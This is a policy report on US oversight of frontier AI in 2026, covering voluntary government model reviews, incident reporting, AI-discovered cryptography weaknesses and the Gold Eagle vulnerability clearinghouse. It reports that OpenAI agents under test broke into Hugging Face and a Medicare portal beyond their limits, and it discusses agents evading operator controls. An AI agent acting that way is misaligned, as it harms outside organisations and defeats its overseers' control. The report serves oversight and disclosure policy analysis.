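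Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. By testing a nearly finished model, the government learns more about what customers will get and avoids wasting scarce testers on versions the developer will discard. But it also learns of a jump in capabilities late, possibly after the model has caused harm during training or internal tests, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

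No public list shows which developers have joined the framework, and attending a briefing or commenting on a draft is not the same as joining. No designation of a model appears to be public either, so the NSA may have designated several models or none. The framework itself was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers as one of the things outsiders did not know.

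Even the companies at the August meeting have had to work largely from memory, because officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text of the rules, Axios reported in September. Its sources also said that nobody had settled how a company should approach the government or who would review its models. The framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before release.

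On 16 October the NSA, CISA and CAISI's parent institute partly addressed that last omission with ten voluntary practices, including reporting, for handling incidents during training and evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. In an ordinary cyber incident, by contrast, the computer system is the target.

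### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first prominent test of the finished framework. OpenAI issued its warning about the model three days after the White House meeting. It began releasing Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations and said that paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. The company reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

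OpenAI had told the administration about the delay and planned to test Astra with government agencies. That is good evidence of contact, but it does not show that an agency chose the release date, picked the first users or approved the launch. Neither OpenAI nor the government has said publicly that Astra is a covered frontier model.

The 27 days between the warning and Astra's release are consistent with a 30-day review, but also with OpenAI's explanation that it was slowing the release because of the model's cyber capabilities. OpenAI said publicly that GPT-5.6's limited launch was the government's idea. Its different account of Astra makes a similar request less likely, though a request made under a confidential framework might not be disclosed.

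### Is voluntary access enough?

At a Senate hearing the day after Trump signed the order, Senator Mark Warner told Bessent that a purely voluntary regime would put the banking system and national security at risk, FedScoop reports. Bessent replied that the order "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety". He said the large banks were working hard on their standards and other industries could learn from them.

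Bessent's answer only partly meets Warner's objection. Even a well-defended bank benefits from early warning, and a voluntary scheme fails if the one developer with a dangerous model stays out. Warner's position has its own difficulty, because a compulsory scheme would need a law from Congress and enough agency staff to test every model on time. Rajeev Gupta, a co-founder of the insurer Cowbell, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* that the government "simply isn't equipped" to oversee frontier models alone. He suggested a developer-funded public-private body with regulatory authority.

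Developers worried more about delay. Some industry officials had pushed to cut the draft's 90-day access period to 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the May draft with the signed text by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order cut the period to 30 days, a change Bessent had left out of his testimony. BGR found one other notable change, a requirement that the lead agencies also consult the Commerce secretary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed order, Fortune (2026) reports.

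The secrecy drew objections from both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said that a rulebook does not work if only tech companies know what is in it, according to Fortune (2026). People in the industry told Semafor that companies that officials had not briefed might stay out because they knew too little about the scheme.

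Some secrecy is justified, because a published benchmark would show attackers which skills the NSA fears most and let developers train models to score just below the threshold. These reasons don't justify keeping the rest of the framework secret, such as the procedure for applying or the rules for choosing partners. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler screening test, based on computing power or capability, so that developers can tell whether to expect a review.

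The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA helps set the threshold and then decides whether each model meets it, with no outside check on its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't rely on developers for money, assess the standards independently, and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, fears that officials could otherwise use the choice of partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives that fear some basis.

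Critics on both left and right say the scheme has become compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the case on 26 June, citing the Fable 5 suspension and the limits on GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress agrees, although it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The events of June support this view, since one company lost access to its own product and another waited for approval. Astra's release is weaker evidence, because OpenAI appears to have set the timetable itself. But a developer may comply with a request because it expects an export control order if it refuses.

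### What the White House Accord adds

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that on 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now owned by SpaceX. Earlier that day Cairncross had said the administration wanted to avoid a "top-down regulatory regime", according to MeriTalk.

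The Accord concerns what companies do internally, so it doesn't change section 3 or the CAISI agreements. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that the companies and the administration set on 3 December for carrying it out. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and the companies are to announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

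An auditor could in principle examine a model during training, months before a 30-day government review would begin. Such an audit could have caught behaviour like that of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. However, the company hires its own auditor, and none of the milestones in CNA's report requires the company to send the findings to an agency or give officials access to a model.

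## What happens when the developer knows first?

The framework for covered models deals with models that a developer chooses to show the government. In 2026, developers also discovered that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems and that their models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. No agency was in a position to see this, and the framework did not oblige developers to report it.

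The table follows three cases through the same stages, counting days from the start of each event.

| Case | Event | Developer finds out | Government learns | Public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (day 9) | No confirmed date | 16 July (day 5), from Hugging Face; 26 August (day 46), OpenAI's full report |
| OpenAI agents enter an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August (day 44 to 74) | 10 September (day 84) | No confirmed date |
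| AI finds weaknesses in cryptography | Date withheld | At the time of the event | "Promptly", date withheld | 2 December |

### Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. A victim can see that someone has broken in, but usually only the developer has the records that connect the intrusion to a particular model and test. A government that hears only from the victim may treat the case as ordinary crime and miss what it reveals about the model.

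OpenAI notified the government 84 days after its agents entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company did not know about the incident for at least the first 44 days. It then took between 10 and 40 days to report it, depending on when in August it found out. Most reporting laws count the deadline from discovery, so even a strict deadline would have shortened only this second period. To discover such incidents sooner, a developer has to monitor its agents while they are running.

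A developer needs time to check its logs and stop the agents, so a delay of a few days would be easy to justify. A delay of 40 days would not be, because the portal's operator could have been checking its own records during that time, and the developer can state in a first report that the facts are incomplete.

### The warning of 2 December

In the cryptography case, the companies found a weakness before anyone is known to have used it. On 2 December, ONCD, the NSA and CISA announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies named no company, discovery or algorithm (Robinson, 2026, *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed*). They did say that the latest US models had solved some previously unsolved mathematical problems. The agencies and the companies jointly assessed that there was no "immediate and widespread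 threat". The agencies also promised more contact with AI developers, cloud providers, chip companies and infrastructure operators (MeriTalk, *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*).

The NSA issued a more worried release the same day. It described the discoveries, along with the older concern about quantum computers, as "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. Robinson reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements and that the agencies did not answer its questions. The statements can both be right if the danger is mainly to stored data that must stay secret for years.

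Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA's seven-page guidance tells operators of national security systems to find and remove several cryptographic methods that the government has not approved for those systems, including some that widely protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies. It allows larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography libraries of the Go programming language, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for encrypted connections and digital signatures, were probably broken or much weaker than people had believed. The NSA has not confirmed his reading, and its guidance does not say that any listed method is broken. The methods' presence on the list is weak evidence of a new attack, because the government currently approves none of them for national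 security systems.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement with more information. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they do not affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies had told the government "promptly" and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

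Without dates, outsiders can't check whether "promptly" is accurate. The companies' plans may be better evidence of how seriously they take the findings. They now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, though they had earlier expected to finish several years from now. That would be a large expense for a minor problem, although companies that sell AI also benefit from looking responsible.

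### Anthropic's lattice papers

Two days before the agencies' warning, Anthropic published its four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It had shared the results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). That gave them 14 days before publication. The US government also received drafts in advance.

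The main result is an attack that a large quantum computer could run on "structured" lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes them efficient. The size of the problem depends on *n*, the size of each structured component, and *k*, roughly the number of components. If *k* stays fixed, the attack takes about *n*^O(log *n*) steps, which grows much more slowly than an exponential.

In a simplified comparison, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 multiplies the work by 2^256 for an attack that takes 2^*n* steps, but by only 2^17, or about 131,000, for one that takes *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps. Designers who had planned to make such systems safer by increasing *n* would gain far less than they had expected.

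ML-KEM and ML-DSA scale up by increasing *k* while keeping *n* at 256, so the speed-up does not apply as they grow. The simplified formula also leaves out constants and the effect of *k*, which make the real attack hopeless at today's sizes. The review group calculated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions.

Anthropic stated similar limits. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic tried to extend the method to widely deployed systems and could not. The company found no better attack using ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice system. But it called the result "a limited signal" that researchers might later find weaknesses in structured lattices. The other three papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices, which are slower.

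The reviewers advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. Daniele Micciancio of UC San Diego, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, said that stopping would leave companies on older methods such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources.

### Were the two disclosures connected?

On 2 December, it was reasonable to think that the agencies' warning about attacks found by AI was connected to Anthropic's lattice research, because Anthropic had just published such an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* presented the research as one of the advances the NSA had in mind, and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, also linked the research to the warning.

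Other details did not fit. As Matishak and Martin noted, the NSA referred to several companies, and it left the lattice-based standards in place. It would hardly have told everyone to adopt those standards faster if it had lost confidence in them. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), offered two explanations. Either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to solve one of the problems behind today's cryptography, or the NSA was broadly worried about the lattice result.

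The companies said in their 5 December statement that the weaknesses reported to the government are "unrelated" to the lattice papers, which largely settles the question. The White House circulated the statement, which suggests that officials agree with it. The statement is also consistent with Carter's first explanation but does not prove it, because the companies have not said which algorithms are affected or what kind of computer an attack would need.

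### Confusion, and the reasons for secrecy

Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the week's announcements left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the danger. Bitcoin fell sharply while shares in cybersecurity companies rose. One US official said that people did not need to hoard food. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly.

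Before the government had said anything, the review group's website went live on Sunday 29 November, and an Anthropic engineer posted a link to it. According to The Tech Portal, readers took this as a sign of a breakthrough, though he then explained that the group was independent and that his post was not an announcement. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people.

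His complaint is fair, because an early statement that deployed systems were safe would have revealed little about the method. But such a statement might not have stopped the rumours. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already written on the Friday that a coming result would not endanger deployed systems, and the speculation continued over the weekend.

In the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), Mark Dalton criticises the NSA for a different mismatch, between the word "immediately" and a list of six actions that would take months or years. Some have to happen in order, because an organisation cannot issue new digital certificates until it has set up the authorities that sign them. Dalton reads the advice as "immediately begin", and warns that an operator who reads it as "immediately finish" could cause outages. He also welcomes the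 added urgency, "even if it is slightly alarmist".

The argument for withholding details is stronger here than for an ordinary software flaw. A software maker can publish details once a patch is ready, but replacing a weak algorithm everywhere takes years. Until it is replaced, a published method would help anyone with access to the affected systems or to old encrypted data. Other laboratories could also learn from even a partial description which problem is worth attacking. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and discovery dates. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping users develop such attacks.

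Secrecy would harm defenders if they needed the details to choose a remedy. Dalton argues that they mostly don't, because the steps are the same however alarming the disclosure is. That is true of the overall migration, but an organisation with limited staff would want to know whether its elliptic-curve or RSA systems are in greater danger so that it could decide which to migrate first.

Some companies know more than the public does. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something", according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Cloudflare was one of eight technology companies that endorsed the government's guidance that day. Briefing a company that protects much of the web makes sense, but it gives the company an advantage over competitors that have only the public information.

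### How to disclose a capability

Coordinated disclosure usually means reporting a single flaw to the organisation that can repair it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) adapts the idea to model abilities that help with both legitimate work and serious harm. In its scheme, a finder, who may be a developer or an outside researcher, sends evidence to a coordinator. The coordinator passes noteworthy reports to defenders, who analyse them further and respond. Reporting could be voluntary, compulsory or a mixture.

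The cryptography disclosures roughly followed this pattern. The companies made the discoveries, government offices coordinated, and at least one large infrastructure company received a briefing. But three offices signed the statement, one of them issued a second text in a different tone, and none had a public mandate to coordinate such reports. A single coordinator would have made it easier to give everyone the same account of how serious the danger was.

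News of a capability also needs to reach more organizations than news of a software flaw. If one company's model can break a certain kind of system, rival models may soon be able to do the same. Their developers need to know so that they can test their own models and add safeguards. Standards bodies need time to judge alternatives, and operators need instructions they can follow. Most of these recipients do not need the working method. A sensible coordinator would give it only to the few people who must verify it, and tell everyone else which systems are affected, how urgent the problem is and what the remedy is.

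The report should let the coordinator judge whether the capability is real and how soon others will have it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group asks laboratories to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Failed attacks matter because a system that survived a long attack deserves more trust than one that nobody tested. A report on any cyber capability would also need the model version, the tools and computing budget, the success rate, and how much help the model had from skilled people. It should say whether the model's safeguards were on and who else has access to the model.

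It is harder to decide what should trigger a report. Waiting until developers are certain would delay the warning, by 25 days in the case of GPT-6 Astra, but reporting every improvement would give the coordinator more test results than it could review. A workable trigger might combine a fixed list of results, such as a practical attack on a widely used algorithm, with a duty to report when a developer restricts a model or pauses work because of what the model can do. Either decision would indicate that the developer itself considers the result important.

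*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) extends the idea. It proposes a standard report form for outside researchers, legal protection for good-faith testing, and a centre that passes reports to every affected developer, because the same flaw often appears in many models. This scheme would catch problems that a developer misses or prefers not to report. It would have helped little with the cryptography findings, because outsiders had no access to the unreleased models.

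Central reporting faces two serious objections. First, a collection of reports on dangerous capabilities would be an attractive target for spies, and each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. CBS News raises the related danger that thieves could steal new code-breaking methods from the laboratories themselves. Second, the NSA collects foreign communications and might prefer to keep a useful weakness secret. In this case it warned the public. Two companies had found weaknesses independently, so the NSA had good reason to think that a foreign laboratory could too.

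The federal requirement to report also ended soon after O'Brien and colleagues published their proposal. President Biden's 2023 executive order had required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Which laws would have required a report?

Several governments do require developers to report incidents. The table applies their rules to the three cases.

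| Law | Deadline | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Arguable | Probably not | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Possibly | Possibly | No |
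| US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | None, sharing is voluntary | No duty | No duty | No duty |

Since 1 January 2026, California's law has required developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most types of incident on its list involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage. One type, which requires no physical harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

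The Hugging Face attack might fit that description, because the agents were being tested for cyber skill, not deception. That would depend largely on whether they had deceived OpenAI or had simply gone beyond their limits. If the law applied, OpenAI had to report the attack to California by 4 August. California is allowed but not required to pass such reports to federal agencies.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. If a 72-hour rule had covered the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI would have had to report it by 3 September at the latest, a week before it did.

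The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, sets deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. If the five-day limit applied, OpenAI's report on Hugging Face was due by 25 July, and its report on the Medicare portal by 5 September at the latest. But the models involved may not have been on the EU market, and it is uncertain how far the duty covers incidents outside the EU.

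None of these incident rules covers the cryptography findings, because discovering a weakness during a test is not an incident. Two other provisions come closer. California requires large developers to send regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks when a model passes a threshold of training computation. But quarterly summaries are slow, and the computation threshold indicates only that a model is large. The companies could therefore have lawfully withheld the findings whose disclosure led three US offices to issue a joint warning.

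### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The 2015 federal law makes voluntary reporting less risky for companies. It protects them from certain lawsuits when they share "cyber threat indicators", such as signs of an attack or details of a security vulnerability, and it exempts what they send from public records requests. It also lets competitors exchange this information without breaching antitrust law, which matters when two rival laboratories find related weaknesses.

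The law fits AI findings imperfectly. Details of a specific cryptographic weakness and the traces an agent leaves in a victim's network probably count as indicators, but a report that a model has become much better at finding flaws in general may not. To be protected from lawsuits, a company must also generally send its information to the federal government through the Department of Homeland Security, so a developer that goes straight to the NSA may not be protected.

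Congress has renewed the law only for short periods. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November and then extended it to 30 September 2026. Information a company shares after that date is protected only if Congress has renewed the law again. While renewal is uncertain, a developer's lawyers may advise the company to share less or to wait.

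## How are flaws found by AI passed on and repaired?

Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for software flaws, also relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, because companies send it information voluntarily. In section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, President Trump gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Its job is to keep participants from scanning the same software twice, to find and confirm vulnerabilities, and to coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches.

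The other parts of section 2 mostly concern the government's own defences. Within the same 30 days, the Secretary of War and the committee for national security systems had to prioritise the cyber defence of their networks, and CISA had to issue directives to civilian agencies. The budget office had to look for grant money for people developing AI that detects flaws, and the federal personnel office had 60 days to expand its hiring of cyber specialists.

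The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, and said it had already begun to take in and rank flaws.

### Who runs Gold Eagle

Treasury houses the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, and the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA support it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle feeds into CISA's existing programme for passing flaws on to software makers, so The Stack's *Gold Eagle* described the new system as CISA "with some extra bits".

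Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the platform that receives reports. As a federally funded research centre, the institute must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies. The law firm K&L Gates, in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), sees the choice of a neutral body as deliberate, because companies are more willing to give one sensitive information. But the institute must also fully disclose its affairs to its government sponsor, the Department of War, which includes the NSA.

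### From a report to a patch

A bank that uses an AI model to find a flaw in a file-transfer program can report it directly to the program's maker, as researchers have long done. It can also report the flaw through the government, using either Gold Eagle, which handles reports produced with AI, or VINCE, the web platform CISA uses for coordinated disclosure. In guidance quoted in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, CISA advises people to keep using VINCE for traditional reports, though some earlier press accounts treated VINCE as the core of Gold Eagle.

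The *Vulnerability Reporting Form* of the CERT Coordination Center, part of a Carnegie Mellon institute, asks for the product and version, a technical description with a demonstration if possible, the access an attacker would need, what the attacker would gain, and the tools used to find the flaw. The center has run the VINCE reporting system since 2020. CISA scheduled a successor, VINCE-NT, for 17 September and required all reports meant for CISA to go through it after 17 November.

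Gold Eagle first checks whether a report is valid and new. Duplicates are common because many teams point similar models at the same popular software. When CISA's analysts do this check by hand, they look for an existing CVE (the public identifier of a known vulnerability) and search old cases and publications, according to slides in the Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026). K&L Gates says that Gold Eagle uses frontier AI to sort reports at scale. Some duplicates are hard to recognise because, as in the PHP case, one root cause can be attacked in more than one way, so two correct reports could look like two separate flaws.

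Jamison (2026) explains in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* that a report that meets CISA's requirements then opens a case in VINCE. An analyst puts the bank in touch with the program's maker and asks the maker to confirm the flaw. If necessary, a laboratory tests how much damage the flaw could do. Confirmation therefore still depends on the maker's engineers having time to look.

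CISA and the CERT Coordination Center rank confirmed flaws using a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. It sorts flaws by how urgently someone needs to act, rather than by a numerical score. A White House official told reporters that engineers from industry and government would then work together on the fixes.

The maker needs full details of the flaw to write a patch. Gold Eagle is also supposed to send validated information to system operators, federal agencies and critical infrastructure companies. In July its administrators were still building a way to do this without leaks. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* aims for CISA, the maker and the finder to disclose the flaw publicly at the same time. If the maker doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable schedule, CISA may disclose the flaw 45 days after first trying to contact the maker,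 even without a patch.

### How much has it repaired?

Neither the administration's launch statement nor CISA's August announcement, as Jamison describes it, gave the number of reports, confirmed flaws or patches. Outsiders therefore cannot check the White House's July promise of "speed and scale never seen before".

The nearest public figures come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, by Katie Moussouris, reports that developers had patched only 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid bugs listed there, or about 6%. It also reports that part of the dashboard had not changed since 22 May, so the real number may have been higher. The figures cover one company's reports a few months after its model appeared, when many repairs were probably still under way. Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, advises the government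 to measure repair rates and times before and after starting a programme to learn whether it helped.

### Promises and overlap

Nobody in the Gold Eagle programme can order a private company to write or install a patch, so the programme cannot "ultimately ensure the security of our nation's software and networks", as the White House said it would. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations choose what to patch first.

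Moussouris adds that Gold Eagle can stop duplicate scanning only among its participants, and that everyone else will keep scanning what they like and reporting to maintainers directly. Shortly before Gold Eagle launched, the private sector had set up similar schemes, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites, and Athena, led by the security company Chainguard. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the administration did not name Gold Eagle's participants, although Anthropic has said it will take part.

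CISA says Gold Eagle supplements private efforts and doesn't replace them. That is a reasonable aim, but a maintainer could receive reports of the same flaw from Akrites, Athena and Gold Eagle and have to compare all three. To prevent this, the schemes would have to share their lists of known reports, which their participants might not want the government to see.

### Unpaid maintainers

Much of the software that banks and hospitals use includes open-source components, which anyone can inspect and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of these components, and they told Cybersecurity Dive that AI-generated bug reports had overwhelmed them, though some of the reports were startlingly accurate. Even when a report is accurate, someone has to reproduce the fault, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else.

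Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director, called open-source developers "important partners" in Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse would help them if it removed false and duplicate reports before passing the rest on, and even more if its engineers included working fixes. But a maintainer has to review a stranger's fix with particular care, since a malicious change could reach every user. Moussouris wants governments to pay maintainers and to require software companies to spend part of their profits on the open-source code they use. She also suggests making commercial vendors legally liable for flaws, and says that voluntary investment has plainly fallen short. Section 2 includes none of these measures and seeks grant money only for detecting vulnerabilities.

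### Companies' fear of exposure

A company that reports a flaw may worry that a regulator will punish it or that customers will use the report in a lawsuit. Shane Barney, a former head of security at the US immigration service, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that the limited detail about legal protection could make companies hesitate, especially if no fix exists. Banks have more reason to worry than most other companies, because Treasury also houses one of their regulators.

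The 2015 Act partly addresses this fear. It shields companies from certain lawsuits and public records requests, preserves legal privilege, and limits how regulators can use the information. But K&L Gates warns that a report sent through a university's platform may not count as sharing with the federal government. A senior official also said in July that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the Act. A separate federal programme for critical infrastructure information also protects submissions from disclosure and regulatory use, but only if the government has validated them.

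The risk also depends on what a bank reports. Reporting a flaw in a commercial program reveals little about the bank, which may not even use the affected version. A report that names the bank's own unpatched servers is much more sensitive, and Gold Eagle rarely needs that information. Even if the law protected the report, a bank examiner could still find those servers in an ordinary inspection.

A central store of unpatched flaws would attract thieves, as Moussouris points out, and so would a collection of reports on dangerous capabilities. Keeping working exploits separate from the case records and deleting them after the repair would limit the damage from a theft, but engineers still need some of that material while they write and test a fix.

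### Flaws that the NSA might want to keep

A flaw in a foreign ministry's software is valuable to the NSA's intelligence work only while it stays unpatched. The Treasury secretary must consult the NSA's director on the clearinghouse, so the agency has a stake in a system meant to get such flaws fixed.

The US government normally handles this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which "equities" are the agencies' competing interests. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a new flaw that isn't publicly known submits it with a recommendation to disclose it to the maker or keep it secret. The NSA runs the secretariat, which notifies other agencies with an interest in the flaw. If they disagree, the case goes to a review board with members from the intelligence and defence agencies and from civilian departments, including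 Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, military operations and law enforcement. If the members can't reach a consensus, they vote, and an agency that disputes the result can appeal to more senior officials. The board can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as telling users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw. Each year, it reviews the flaws it has kept secret.

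The charter states that disclosure is in the national interest in the vast majority of cases. But the individual decisions are secret, so outsiders can't tell how often the board chooses to disclose.

A flaw that a company reports through CISA's disclosure programme skips this process. CISA takes part in the VEP, but under CISA's policy the VEP's members do not decide what happens to reports collected under the programme. So if the bank's report opens a case in VINCE, the NSA cannot ask the board to delay telling the maker.

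The exemption in CISA's policy, which predates Gold Eagle, may not cover everything the new system does. Under Section 2(d), the clearinghouse is to discover flaws as well as receive them, and an official said it would use closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos to search for them. A flaw that a government engineer finds this way seems to be a government discovery, which the VEP exists to review. It is also unclear what happens to a report that Gold Eagle receives but doesn't send to VINCE. K&L Gates found in late July that the administration had published no guidance on confidentiality or on how it would set priorities.

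If someone at the NSA sees a report, the exemption also does not stop them from using the flaw before users have patched it. A published rule against such use would reassure companies, although they would have to trust the government to obey it. AI has also weakened the case for keeping flaws secret. Rivals' models can probably soon find the same flaws, so a secret flaw loses its intelligence value sooner and leaves American users exposed in the meantime.

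### Why repair is the bottleneck

The number of vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025, according to *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In October, 17,049 were published, nearly four times as many as in October 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 1,400 or so flaws that month, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). It fixed more than 1,200 in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, The Business Times reports.

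AI probably explains much of this increase, but the counts cannot show how much because CVE records don't identify who or what found a flaw. IBM's security researchers counted a 578% rise in disclosures across several major products, but said their data did not establish AI as the direct cause.

The danger has grown more slowly than the number of published vulnerabilities. Attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 vulnerabilities, about 1.4% of the year's total. That count is a minimum, since some attacks go unnoticed and attackers may still use flaws published in October. But a recount of the CVE records found that the group needing urgent patches had not grown much. If defenders could identify the dangerous flaws in advance, they could patch most of the others later.

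Defenders also have less time to repair flaws. The security company VulnCheck reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Nicole Perlroth, a writer on cybersecurity, gives an average of minus seven days, meaning that attackers typically strike before a fix exists. The two figures may not conflict, because a few flaws that attackers had used secretly for months could pull the average far below the median. Speed matters most after someone publishes a working demonstration of an attack. CrowdStrike found that 88% of the attacks that used public demonstrations came within 48 hours of the demonstration's release.

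Hiring helps with repairs only up to a point. Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws exposed by Mythos. New people can install patches fairly quickly, but they take longer to learn which old payment systems will fail if someone changes a component they depend on.

### A queue for testing

Untested patches pile up when they arrive faster than a team can test them. In an invented example, a hospital's technical team receives eight patches a month and can test ten, so it keeps up. Then discovery rises tenfold, bringing 80 patches a month, while the team doubles its capacity to 20. If *a* patches arrive each month and the team can test *c*, the backlog after *t* months is (*a* − *c*) × *t*, or 60*t* in this example. A patch that joins the end of the queue at that point waits (*a* − *c*) × *t* ÷ *c* months, or 3*t*.

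| After | Patches received | Patches tested | Backlog | Wait for the newest patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 | 20 | 60 | 3 months |
| 3 months | 240 | 60 | 180 | 9 months |
| 6 months | 480 | 120 | 360 | 18 months |
| 12 months | 960 | 240 | 720 | 36 months |

The team has doubled its output, but the wait for its newest patch is now three years. It would need eight times its original capacity to stop the backlog from growing.

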